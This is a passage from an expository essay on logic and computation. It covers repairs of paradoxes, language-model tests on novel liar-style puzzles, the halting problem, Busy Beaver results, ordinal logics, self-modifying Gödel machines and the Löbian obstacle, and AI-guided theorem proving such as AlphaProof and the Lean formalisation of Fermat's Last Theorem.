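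The argument was consistent, but it was still incomplete and open to objection. Benzmüller and Scott could not get their provers to show that a God-like being is possible until they took a footnote of Gödel's literally and assumed that any number of positive properties, even infinitely many, combine into a positive one. Scott's version also implies that whatever is true is necessarily true, so nothing could have been otherwise. The philosopher C. Anthony Anderson avoids this by adjusting two definitions and keeping only half of the first assumption, namely that a property and its negation are never both positive. Kirchner and colleagues point out that his version allows several distinct God-like beings.

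Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, has since re-proved in Lean every named theorem from the study with Scott and turned the steps of the argument into a test for automated provers. Six provers together proved 227 of 294 theorems within ten seconds each, and allowing sixty seconds added only five more. Settings mattered much more than extra time. The prover Zipperposition proved 101 theorems in a single mode and 213 with the mixture of strategies its developers recommend.

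### A paradox that came back

Once given Gödel's axioms, Leo-II found the contradiction without human help. People and software made the second discovery together, and the software's part in it is easier to overstate.

The philosopher Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects distinguishes two ways of having a property. A real detective such as Pinkerton *exemplifies* being a detective, while Sherlock Holmes, an abstract object, only *encodes* that property, because the stories attribute it to him. For any condition on properties, the theory provides an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet the condition.

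This is permissive enough to allow a version of Russell's paradox. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let a be the abstract object that encodes only K. If a exemplifies K, then it encodes a property it does not exemplify. That property can only be K, so a does not exemplify K. But if a does not exemplify K, then it encodes a property it does not exemplify, so it exemplifies K. Romane Clark published this paradox in 1978, and George Boolos found it independently. Zalta blocked it with a rule of grammar that prevents a formula containing a claim about encoding from defining a property, which leaves K without a definition.

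Daniel Kirchner, in work for a master's thesis, built a model of the theory inside Isabelle. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017), in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory*, describe what happened next:

1. They wanted to confirm a basic rule for every permitted definition, that an object exemplifies "being an x such that φ" exactly when φ is true of it.
2. For some definitions containing a phrase of the form "the y such that…", they could not derive the rule.
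3. With Isabelle's help, they showed that the rule does not hold generally in models of this kind.
4. They then assumed the rule anyway and derived a contradiction, which they were able to write out using only the theory's own principles.
5. They recognized it as the paradox that Clark had published.

The loophole was that Zalta's rule did not count encoding claims inside a "the" phrase. Let G be a property that everything has, and consider the sentence "the y that is x and encodes a property it does not exemplify has G". If x encodes a property it does not exemplify, the phrase refers to x and the sentence is true. If x doesn't, the phrase refers to nothing, and the theory counts the sentence as false. The sentence is therefore true of exactly the objects that K was supposed to pick out, and it is grammatical.

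Isabelle checked the derivations and showed exactly where one was missing, but humans decided to pursue the missing one. Proof attempts often fail only because nobody has found the right steps, so it took some judgment to treat this failure as a sign of a deeper problem.

The researchers also devised the repair, using Isabelle to test proposals. The later theory allows any formula in a definition but no longer guarantees that the definition picks out a property. A definition fails to pick one out if its condition is true of one object and false of another even though the two necessarily exemplify the same properties. This test is reasonable because two such objects can't differ in whether they exemplify a property. The 2019 paper reports an unexpected benefit. Every formula now expresses a proposition, so the theory's main theorem about possible worlds covers more than before.

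### Can a program search for the repair?

Part of resolving a paradox is mechanical. A derivation of a contradiction uses finitely many assumptions, and dropping any one of them blocks that derivation. A program can try dropping each one and look for a model of the rest. Provers are also good at showing which assumptions an argument doesn't need. Paul Oppenheimer and Zalta used Prover9 to discover that one of the three premises in their reconstruction of Anselm's argument was enough for the conclusion.

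For Gödel's axioms, though, this kind of search would propose dropping, for example, the claim that necessary existence is positive. That removes the contradiction but also defeats the purpose of the argument. Scott's solution instead changes a definition, and a program that is allowed to rewrite definitions has many more options to search through.

The Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy has worked on a method called reformation, which narrows the options by looking for small changes of vocabulary that break the unwanted proof by preventing two expressions from matching. In Russell's paradox, the refutation works because x can be matched with R. If sets and their members belong to different types, the match is impossible, which is essentially the solution Russell adopted. So a program could plausibly find type theory just by looking for a way to block one proof. It would still need a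 reason to prefer type theory to the several alternatives.

In 1908, Ernst Zermelo answered the paradox for sets by letting a condition select members only from a set that already exists. For any set a, there is then a set of the members of a that are not members of themselves, and Russell's reasoning shows that this set is not in a. The reasoning behind the paradox now proves an ordinary theorem, that no set contains everything. A related approach keeps a collection of all sets but calls it a class, which cannot be a member of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic* traces this approach back to Cantor's treatment of the ordinals.

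Quine's New Foundations keeps the set of everything but restricts which conditions can define a set. It must be possible to number a condition's variables so that wherever "x ∈ y" occurs, y's number is one higher than x's. This rules out "x ∈ x", but it also rules out the condition that defines Cantor's diagonal set, so the proof that every set has more subsets than members fails. The theorem itself is false for the set of everything, because all its subsets are among its members.

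Tarski's approach to the liar replaces "true" with a hierarchy of predicates, true₀, true₁ and so on. The American philosopher Saul Kripke objected in 1975 that people often can't know which level they need. Suppose Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. Each would have to use a higher subscript than the other. Kripke keeps a single word "true" and assigns values in rounds. "Snow is white" gets its value from the facts, and "'Snow is white' is true" gets one in the next round. The process continues until another round would change nothing. Kripke calls the sentences that receive a value grounded. The liar never receives one, and neither does "this sentence is true".

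| Response | What blocks the contradiction | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Zermelo | Conditions only select from existing sets | The set of everything, and a set for every condition |
| Quine | Only conditions with a suitable numbering define sets | Cantor's theorem in full generality, and the axiom of choice |
| Tarski | Each truth word applies only to lower levels | A single notion of truth for all sentences |
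| Kripke | Ungrounded sentences have no truth value | The law that every sentence is true or not true, and any way to state truly, in the same language, that the liar is not true |

A program could rank these responses if there were an agreed score. One natural candidate is to keep as many instances as possible of the principle True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A without contradiction. The philosopher Vann McGee showed in 1992 why that doesn't work. Take any sentence S whatever, and use the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence D equivalent to

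True(⌜D⌝) ↔ S.

The instance of the principle for D is then equivalent to True(⌜D⌝) ↔ (True(⌜D⌝) ↔ S), which is equivalent to S by elementary logic. So an instance of the principle about truth can be equivalent to any claim, including a false one about arithmetic. A collection of instances that is as large as consistency allows would have to prove or disprove every sentence. There are infinitely many such collections, they contradict one another, and by the first incompleteness theorem no program can list the members of any of them.

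Mathematicians reached a rough consensus on how to repair set theory, probably because the repair had to preserve a large body of mathematics. Zermelo's system, with some later additions, preserves it, and mathematicians find it comfortable to work in. The liar paradox threatens no comparable body of results. People want to save a handful of convictions about the word "true", but they can't save all of them. Reasonable people weigh these convictions differently, and it isn't clear what further evidence would settle the matter.

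### Language models and unfamiliar paradoxes

A language model's good explanation of the liar paradox may only repeat its training data. More informative tests use puzzles written after the model was trained, or familiar puzzles altered so that the answer changes.

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, built new systems of four to six sentences about one another's truth. A smaller example has three speakers. A says B's statement is true, B says C's is false, and C says A's is false and B's is true. These statements have exactly one solution, though they sound like a paradox. A and B are right, and C is wrong. Kripke's rounds never reach that solution, because each sentence's truth value depends on another that hasn't been settled. Checking all eight combinations of truth values finds it immediately, and even six sentences have only 64 combinations.

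Bae selected 56 systems with exactly one solution and made two more versions of each. One replaced the references that closed a circle with the constants "true" or "false". The other expressed the same conditions as plain logical constraints, without mentioning truth. Four open models had to classify a given sentence as true, false or undetermined, or the whole system as inconsistent.

The models were right on 32 percent of the circular systems and 72 percent of those with the circles removed. They also wrongly answered "inconsistent" 31 percentage points more often on the circular systems. They were right on only 18 percent of the constraint versions, but rarely made this mistake there. The difference was just as large against controls that were equally predictable to the models, so unfamiliar wording doesn't explain it.

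On circular systems with no solution, the models correctly answered "inconsistent" 64 percent of the time. When Bae rewrote the same systems as constraints, they did so only 16 percent of the time. Much of their apparent skill at spotting paradoxes was therefore a habit of answering "inconsistent" when sentences refer to one another in a circle, which gives the right answer for the liar paradox. The effect ranged from 57 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B to about 12 for two of the other models. All four models are small or fairly old, and a model that checked every combination would get these systems right.

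Two studies from 2025 found something similar with ordinary logic puzzles. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, altered 25 classic puzzles in 149 ways, so that the familiar solution no longer worked. The best of the eleven models they tested were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the altered versions, where they often gave the original puzzle's answer. Prompts that called for more structured reasoning helped but did not eliminate the difference. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered 97 well-known puzzles so that common sense gives the answer immediately, and every model did better on the hard originals than on these easy versions.

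These scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which have proved famous open conjectures. They are still a good reason to distrust any test that uses the liar or barber paradox in its usual form. None of the three studies tests whether a model can repair an inconsistent theory. Each has an answer key, whereas a test of repair would have to present a new inconsistent theory and grade the model's choice of what to give up.

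## Self-referential problems that no search can settle

Given enough time, a program could solve all of Bae's puzzles by checking every combination of truth values. Time is not enough for the problem Turing posed in 1936, of telling whether a given program will ever stop. If a program does stop, running it for long enough will show this, but it is hard to establish that a program will never stop.

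### The halting problem

Suppose a program H can always tell correctly whether a program stops when given its own text as input. The trick that Panigrahy and Sharan used against a trusted AI system then works against H. Let D be a program that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops on its own text. D runs forever if H reports that the program stops, and stops otherwise. H is therefore wrong about D when D runs on its own text, so H cannot exist. This is Cantor's argument applied to programs instead of sequences, with D reversing the entries on the diagonal.

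The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but each program still has a right answer. Either a program that prints "stops" or one that prints "never stops" gives it, though we may not know which. Hard cases can also be rare. In 2006 Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that for one common type of machine, whose memory tape has an end, a program can settle a share of cases that approaches 100 percent as the machines get larger. This is possible because most of those machines soon run off the end of the tape.

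A second limit concerns what a formal system can prove about programs. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a machine M that searches through the proofs of a formal system F and stops if it finds a proof that M never stops. M can refer to its own code by the same method as the diagonal lemma. If M stopped, F would have proved that M never stops. But F could also prove that M stops, by checking the finished run, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, M runs forever and F cannot prove that it does.

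The first limit applies to any program, however it works. The second applies only to F, and moving to another system gets around it. F together with Con(F) proves that M never stops. Lucas's contest between a mind and a machine is uneven partly because it allows only the mind to change systems.

### The Busy Beaver problem

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game that makes it possible to measure where the difficulties start. It uses Turing machines, which are very simple computers. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. It also has a fixed number of states. The state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. Here is a complete machine with five states:

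| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go left, state C |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | write 1, go right, state B |
| C | write 1, go right, state D | write 0, go left, state E |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 1, go left, state D |
| E | stop | write 0, go left, state A |

This machine stops after 47,176,870 steps when started in state A on a tape full of zeros. Radó asked for the longest run of any n-state machine that eventually stops, which is S(n), the nth Busy Beaver value. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

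No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem. To find out whether an n-state machine ever stops, one would compute S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never stop. This doesn't prevent people or programs from finding individual values of S(n).

Predictions about how far they would get have been too pessimistic. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady solved it, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the machine above a year earlier, but trillions of others might have run longer before stopping. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved in 2024 that every other machine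 either stops no later than that one or never stops.

### Sorting 181 million machines

A five-state machine has room for ten instructions. Each is either missing, which makes the machine stop there, or one of 20 combinations of symbol, direction and next state. That gives 21¹⁰, or 16,679,880,978,201, machines.

The collaboration's program avoided writing out every machine by starting with one that had no instructions and running it until it reached a missing instruction. It then made a separate copy for each way of filling in that instruction, and repeated the process with each copy. If the first instruction is "write 0, go right, stay in state A", for example, the machine moves right forever and never uses the other nine, so the program can settle about 794 billion machines at once. It also skipped machines that differ from others only in the names of their states, or in having left and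 right swapped. Only 181,385,789 machines remained, about one in 92,000. Like alpha-beta pruning, this method discards only what provably cannot affect the answer.

The program then had to decide, for each remaining machine, whether it stops. The ones that stop are easy, because with five states none runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. For the others, the collaboration wrote "deciders", each of which recognizes some kinds of endless behavior. The simplest detect a machine that repeats itself. Most of the rest look for a set of configurations, meaning combinations of state, head position and tape contents, with three properties:

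- The starting configuration is in the set.
- One step from any configuration in the set leads to another configuration in the set.
- The machine does not stop in any of them.

A machine with such a set can never stop. The proof that MI never becomes MU works the same way, using the set of strings whose number of I's is not a multiple of three. It takes skill to find a type of set that is simple enough for a program to construct but still excludes every configuration where the machine would stop. One of these techniques, which goes back to a program Georgi Georgiev published in 2003, settled over 99.87 percent of the machines that don't simply repeat themselves. It can't keep count, so other deciders handled several thousand machines that behave like counters.

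None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, so people had to prove individually that each one never stops. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps of apparent chaos, so no feasible simulation would have revealed the loop. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

An anonymous contributor, mxdys, combined these pieces into a single proof in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). The proof establishes that each decider is correct, then runs the enumeration and the deciders inside Coq, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq only has to check a 121-line file containing the definitions and the main statement. This is a considerable improvement on Brady's four-state proof, for which he looked through long printouts of the last few machines and determined "to the author's satisfaction"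 that none would stop.

This fits both main views of insight, as search and as choice of concepts. The program did more sorting than any person could have done, and people thought of the kinds of sets it should look for.

### Six states

With six states, even the machines that stop are out of reach of ordinary simulation. Blanchard and colleagues report that S(6) is larger than a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. (In the notation of Boolos's curious inference, that is f(4, 5).)

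BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 machines as undecided as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent ones once. The number had already fallen from 964 on 8 September to 797 at the end of that month, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly report, *TMBR* (2026), which credits AI solvers with much of the drop.

Some of the remaining machines will be much harder, because whether they stop depends on a difficult question about numbers. The collaboration calls such machines Cryptids. The best known is Antihydra, which people identified in June 2024. It amounts to the following rule. Start with 8. If the number is even, multiply it by 3/2. If it is odd, multiply it by 3, subtract 1 and halve the result. This gives

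8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, 454, …

Meanwhile, a counter starts at zero, goes up by two for every even number and goes down by one for every odd number. Antihydra stops if it reaches an odd number while the counter is at zero. In other words, it stops if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

This almost certainly never happens. If each number were odd or even at random, the chance that the counter would ever fall below its current value would be about 0.618. People have followed the sequence far enough for the counter to pass a billion, so the machine would need more than a billion such falls. The chance of that is below 1 in 10²²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Blanchard and colleagues call such a conclusion "probvious", John Conway's blend of "probable" and "obvious". But the numbers are not random, and nobody has a proof. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture,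 a problem about halving even numbers and replacing an odd number x with 3x + 1, which has been unsolved since the 1930s.

Not every Cryptid is so one-sided. The wiki lists one with an estimated 2/5 chance of stopping and a 3/5 chance of running forever.

AI systems now find such descriptions as well. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that runs undecided machines, conjectures compact rules for what happens on the tape, and proves the rules in Lean. For each of eleven six-state machines with no published analysis, it proved that the machine stops if and only if a particular Collatz-like sequence reaches a certain kind of value. This shift from individual cells to a few whole numbers is the kind of change of representation that supporters of the third view value, but it doesn't settle whether the machines stop.

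Conway proved in 1972 that no program can decide all questions of the general Collatz type. His result doesn't show that any particular one is unprovable. Dos Santos and colleagues say it is speculative to suggest that standard set theory might be unable to settle whether six-state Cryptids halt.

### A machine that set theory cannot settle

That idea is no longer speculative for somewhat larger machines. Zermelo's system, with later additions, is now Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard foundation for mathematics. A Turing machine can go through all the proofs in ZF and stop if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but by the second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove that it never stops.

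Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, asked how small a machine with this kind of behavior can be. Theirs had 7,910 states, and it tested a statement that the logician Harvey Friedman had linked to the consistency of a stronger theory. People have since found much smaller ones, as BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records:

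| Date | States | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

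The last three entries have Rocq proofs, written with the help of AI models, that each machine does what its designers intended. Adding the axiom of choice to ZF makes no difference, because it doesn't allow any new proofs that a machine runs forever.

The 215-state machine also puts the value of S(215) beyond ZF, if ZF is sound:

1. Suppose that ZF proves S(215) = b.
2. ZF can verify by calculation that the 215-state machine is still running after b steps.
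3. So ZF can prove that this machine never stops, and therefore that ZF is consistent.
4. The second incompleteness theorem rules that out.

The same argument works for every larger number of states. Aaronson points out in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that any fixed set of axioms can prove only finitely many Busy Beaver values. Nobody knows the smallest number of states for which ZF cannot prove the value. The five-state proof uses nothing beyond ZF, so that number is between 6 and 215. Aaronson (2025) wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether it might be as low as 7, 8 or 9.

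We can prove that some other machines run forever. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state machine that stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. A proof of the hypothesis in November showed that the machine never stops.

As with any Gödel sentence, mathematicians can be no surer that the 215-state machine runs forever than they are that ZF is consistent. They would learn nothing more by looking at the machine's 430 instructions.

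### Adding the missing axiom

If a system cannot prove its own consistency, the obvious repair is to add a statement of its consistency as an axiom. For Peano arithmetic (PA), this statement is written Con(PA). Adding it to PA gives a new system, PA₁, adding Con(PA₁) to PA₁ gives PA₂, and so on. Each new system proves the Gödel sentence of the one before.

A short program can print all these axioms, because it can write out the consistency statement of any system from a description of the system's axioms. So a machine can carry out the repair as well as a person can. But the system PA_ω, which contains all the axioms of PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, still has a Gödel sentence, because a program can list its axioms. One can add Con(PA_ω) to get PA_ω₊₁, and continue in the same way.

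The subscripts are ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω + ω, and eventually ω × ω and beyond. Turing's ordinal logics of 1939 are sequences of systems of this kind. He wanted to know whether going far enough along such a sequence would make every truth of a certain type provable.

Turing proved that every true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical check" is provable as early as level ω + 1. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. If it is true, some version of PA_ω₊₁ proves it in a few lines.

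The words "a version of" are where the difficulty returns. To write down Con(PA_ω), one needs a program that lists the axioms of PA_ω, and many different programs do so. Each of them is in effect a different notation for the ordinal ω. Turing's proof uses a very odd one. In modern terms, it goes like this for a statement A of the right form:

1. Write a program that lists the axioms of PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, but also checks the numbers 0, 1, 2, … one by one. If it ever finds a number that fails the check, it adds the axioms of the system T, which step 2 defines.
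2. Let U be the system with all the axioms that this program lists, and let T be U together with Con(U). (The program mentions T, which depends on the program, but a diagonal construction makes this possible.)
3. If A is true, no number ever fails. U then has exactly the axioms of PA_ω, and T is a version of PA_ω₊₁.
4. T proves A. For suppose that A is false. Then U includes the axioms of T, one of which is Con(U). U therefore proves its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. But T has Con(U) as an axiom, so this is a contradiction.

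This proof does not depend on what A means. It works for Goldbach's conjecture and for the claim that every even number is less than a billion. For the second claim, the program does find a failure, U is inconsistent, and T has a false axiom. So before trusting T, one has to know that the program in step 1 never finds a failure, which is the same as knowing that A is true. Turing recognized this, remarking that one could prove Fermat's last theorem this way if it was true, but that accepting the notation would already assume the theorem.

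### Choosing a notation to trust

In 1962 the American logician Solomon Feferman obtained a much stronger result. He replaced the consistency statement with the principle that, for any formula A(x), if the system proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and every other instance, then A(x) is true of every number. Adding this principle repeatedly, along suitable notations for ordinals, makes every true sentence of arithmetic provable.

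This shifts the difficulty of incompleteness to finding a suitable notation. A notation is genuine if it describes an ordinal, built up properly from smaller ones. Systems with genuine notations prove only true sentences of arithmetic, and by Feferman's theorem, every true sentence is provable in at least one of them. So if a formula of arithmetic could define which notations are genuine, another formula could define which sentences are true, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. Recognizing genuine notations is therefore harder than the halting problem, which a formula of arithmetic can define.

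Turing had hoped to confine intuition to clearly marked steps, and the step he marked was accepting a new notation. A mathematician who works upward through the levels uses intuition, or something that does the same job, each time they accept one.

People are good at this for the small infinite ordinals. The notation for ω is obvious, and the one Gentzen used to prove PA consistent convinces most people who study it. But a programmer can build these notations into a program, or have a program accept a notation only after proving, at a level it has already reached, that the notation is genuine. In 1964, Feferman and the German logician Kurt Schütte independently worked out that, for an important family of systems that deal with sets of numbers, this procedure stops at an ordinal called Γ₀. Anyone who finds the procedure convincing can see that Γ₀ should be acceptable too, but the procedure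 itself never reaches it. A person who followed the procedure strictly wouldn't reach it either, and a program with a more generous rule would get further before it stopped.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

So far the machine has added axioms while its search procedure stayed the same. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can change everything about itself, including how it searches. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and a measure of success. It then does two things in alternation:

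1. It works on its ordinary tasks with whatever methods it has.
2. It searches for a proof that replacing some of its code with particular new code would lead to more expected success than keeping the old code and searching further. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change at once.

Schmidhuber calls the changes globally optimal because the comparison in step 2 accounts for the possibility that a better change might turn up later. The machine could improve its own pruning rules or replace its proof search altogether. This is the most ambitious form of the proposal that search can replace insight.

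Schmidhuber acknowledged that Gödel's theorem limits his Gödel machine, which has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove to be one, however good. It is also very hard to prove how new code will affect a messy world. A 2025 system called the Darwin Gödel Machine dropped the requirement for proof. A language model proposes changes to a programming agent's code, and the system keeps those that do well in tests.

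*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) describes a more specific difficulty, which Löb's theorem creates. Suppose a program takes an action only after proving in a system T that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to hand over control to a faster successor that uses the same rule and the same T. As before, □A means that T proves A.

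1. The successor will take an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. The first program can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. So for each action a, the first program knows that if the successor does a, then □(a is safe).
3. To approve of the successor, it needs to know that if the successor does a, then a is safe. The natural way to get there is □(a is safe) → a is safe.
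4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if T proves that a is safe.

The first program cannot trust its successor just because they both reason the same way. It would therefore have to check every action the successor might take in advance, which would leave little point in having a faster successor.

A program can approve of a successor that uses a weaker system. If T₁ is T together with the principle that whatever T proves is true, a program using T₁ can approve of a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only of programs that use something weaker than T. A program that started with a hundred such principles would have none left after a hundred generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some partial ways around this, each with drawbacks. For modest changes there may be an easier way. A program can sometimes prove that new code does exactly what the old code did,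 only faster, and this proof doesn't require assuming that whatever T proves is true.

The obstacle comes from insisting on proof. People trust their future reasoning without proving it sound, because it has been fairly reliable so far, and a program can do the same. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It learns to trust its own future probabilities. It also comes to assign high probability to the statement that the system it reasons in has no short proof of a contradiction, where the limit on what counts as "short" can grow extremely fast as the algorithm runs. This doesn't conflict with Löb's or Gödel's theorems, because the algorithm assigns that probability without having a proof. The algorithm is far too slow to be useful, but it shows that this sort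 of self-trust is computable.

### Whether people do better

Human success at the halting problem could never directly show that people are exempt from the limit it places on programs. The problem has infinitely many cases, and for any finite list of them, some program prints the right answers. Indirect evidence is still possible, such as a type of machine whose behavior people regularly work out but programs never do. The Busy Beaver machines are a good place to look for it, because nobody designed them to favor people or programs.

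The best evidence for human insight is the thirteen five-state machines that the deciders couldn't handle. People worked out what these machines were doing, in some cases after years of effort. But all their arguments were formalized in Coq, so they used no reasoning that a formal system couldn't express. Programs have also become much better at producing such arguments. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the four-state proof without human help beyond the prompt. The original proofs were already public, though 70 percent of the model's versions were shorter. For six-state machines, many of the recent solutions come from AI, and neither people nor programs have solved Antihydra. If people had some insight into these questions that programs lack, one might expect it to have helped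 by now.

People do, however, get past the limits on a single system. One example involves New Foundations, Quine's alternative set theory. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), quoting the Busy Beaver wiki on Mastodon, someone used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November to find a 192-state machine that stops if and only if New Foundations is inconsistent. If the theory is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. But Holmes had already proved it consistent by reasoning outside it, so we know the machine runs forever.

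GPT-6 Astra also reasoned outside the theory. It found an argument that a close relative of New Foundations can interpret New Foundations, meaning that one can translate every axiom of New Foundations into a theorem of the relative. A contradiction in New Foundations would then become a contradiction in the relative. Nobody had known the result, and the argument differs from Holmes and Wilshaw's. Claude Fable 5.2 turned the argument into a proof in Lean. Comparing the strength of two systems from outside both is the kind of step that was supposed to set people apart.

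Search may not be able to decide which axioms to believe. People chose all the axioms of ZF. They added one of the most powerful, replacement, in the 1920s, after Abraham Fraenkel and Thoralf Skolem noticed that Zermelo's original system could not prove the existence of some sets that mathematicians took for granted. Logicians still argue about stronger axioms, partly by judging whether their consequences seem right. A program could take part in that argument, but none has yet proposed an axiom that mathematicians adopted.

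## What searches guided by trained models have changed

The classical provers had no good way to score unfinished proofs or to come up with lemmas. A trained model can help with both by estimating how far a proof is from the end and proposing steps like those that worked in its training.

### Learning to search by playing

The method comes from board games. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with the rules of chess but no human games or piece values. It uses a neural network, which is in effect a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each legal move and a value for the position between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).

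These numbers tell the program where to search. Suppose it has examined a position N times and tried move a on n(a) of those occasions, and let Q(a) be the average value of the positions that a led to. The program next tries the move with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)),

where the constant c controls how adventurous the search is. Take c = 1 and N = 100. Move A has P = 0.8, 90 tries and an average value of 0.10. Move B has P = 0.2, 10 tries and an average of 0.05. A scores about 0.19 and B about 0.23, so the program looks at B again although B seems worse. Unpromising moves get less and less attention, but the program never discards one for good, which was the main danger of Shannon's type B programs.

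AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. After each game, training shifts the network's probabilities toward the moves that the search tried most often, and its evaluations of positions toward the game's actual result. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better training examples. After four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero made up for this difference by being more selective about which moves it explored. Simon had expected such selectivity to matter more in chess than it did for Deep Blue.

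### From chess to Lean

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, applies this method to Lean. A position is the list of goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a short command such as "use induction on n" or "apply this lemma". There are infinitely many tactics, so the network writes a few likely ones instead of rating them all, and Lean works out which goals remain after each. The network also estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. If a tactic splits a goal into two, AlphaProof uses the estimate for the harder one.

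The network can learn from finished proofs to estimate how many tactics remain. If a proof took twelve tactics in a row, the position after the fifth was seven tactics from the end.

AlphaProof had no opponent to supply new positions, so it needed many problems to train on. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still use them as problems. It tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, and trained on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. The main training run used about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

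For very hard problems, a language model wrote variants, such as special cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof trained on those before returning to the original. In this way it solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A geometry program solved a fourth, and their combined score would have earned a silver medal. However, people had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

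The geometry program's predecessor, AlphaGeometry, came closer to inventing something. As Chen and Jiang explain, its language model proposes auxiliary points that the problem doesn't mention, such as the midpoint of a side. A separate program then deduces what it can from the enlarged diagram. After training on over 100 million computer-generated problems, the system solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems. Much like a lemma, an auxiliary point is absent from the problem statement but makes the proof short. Still, a midpoint is already a defined concept in geometry, whereas Gödel had to define his provability predicate before he could use it.

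### Language models that write whole proofs

AlphaProof's network was built for Lean alone. General language models can write a proof in any notation, because they learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from everything before it. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) argues that this task can require any amount of understanding. He takes a page from an algebraic geometry textbook and hides one symbol. A reader who knows only the style can guess that the symbol names a point, while one who follows the geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain which point. He concludes that a system that is very good at such predictions must have some sort of understanding. However, a model might also fill in the symbol because it saw that page in training.

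In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They wrote their solutions in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Since then, companies have increasingly run such models as agents, which use tools, divide up a task and work on its parts at the same time.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how large a search guided by a trained model can get. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, and in August 2026 Claude produced the first complete Lean version of the proof. Anthropic reports that this took 11 days, with little human direction. According to its account, Claude worked on individual statements and posted each one to a shared graph of which statements depend on which, adding the proof once it had passed. The finished graph contained 29,511 theorems in 13 million lines.

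Claude had to choose thousands of intermediate statements, which a classical prover that avoids lemmas could not have done. But Claude was following a proof that people had already published, so many of those choices had precedents in the literature.

### What AI proved in 2026

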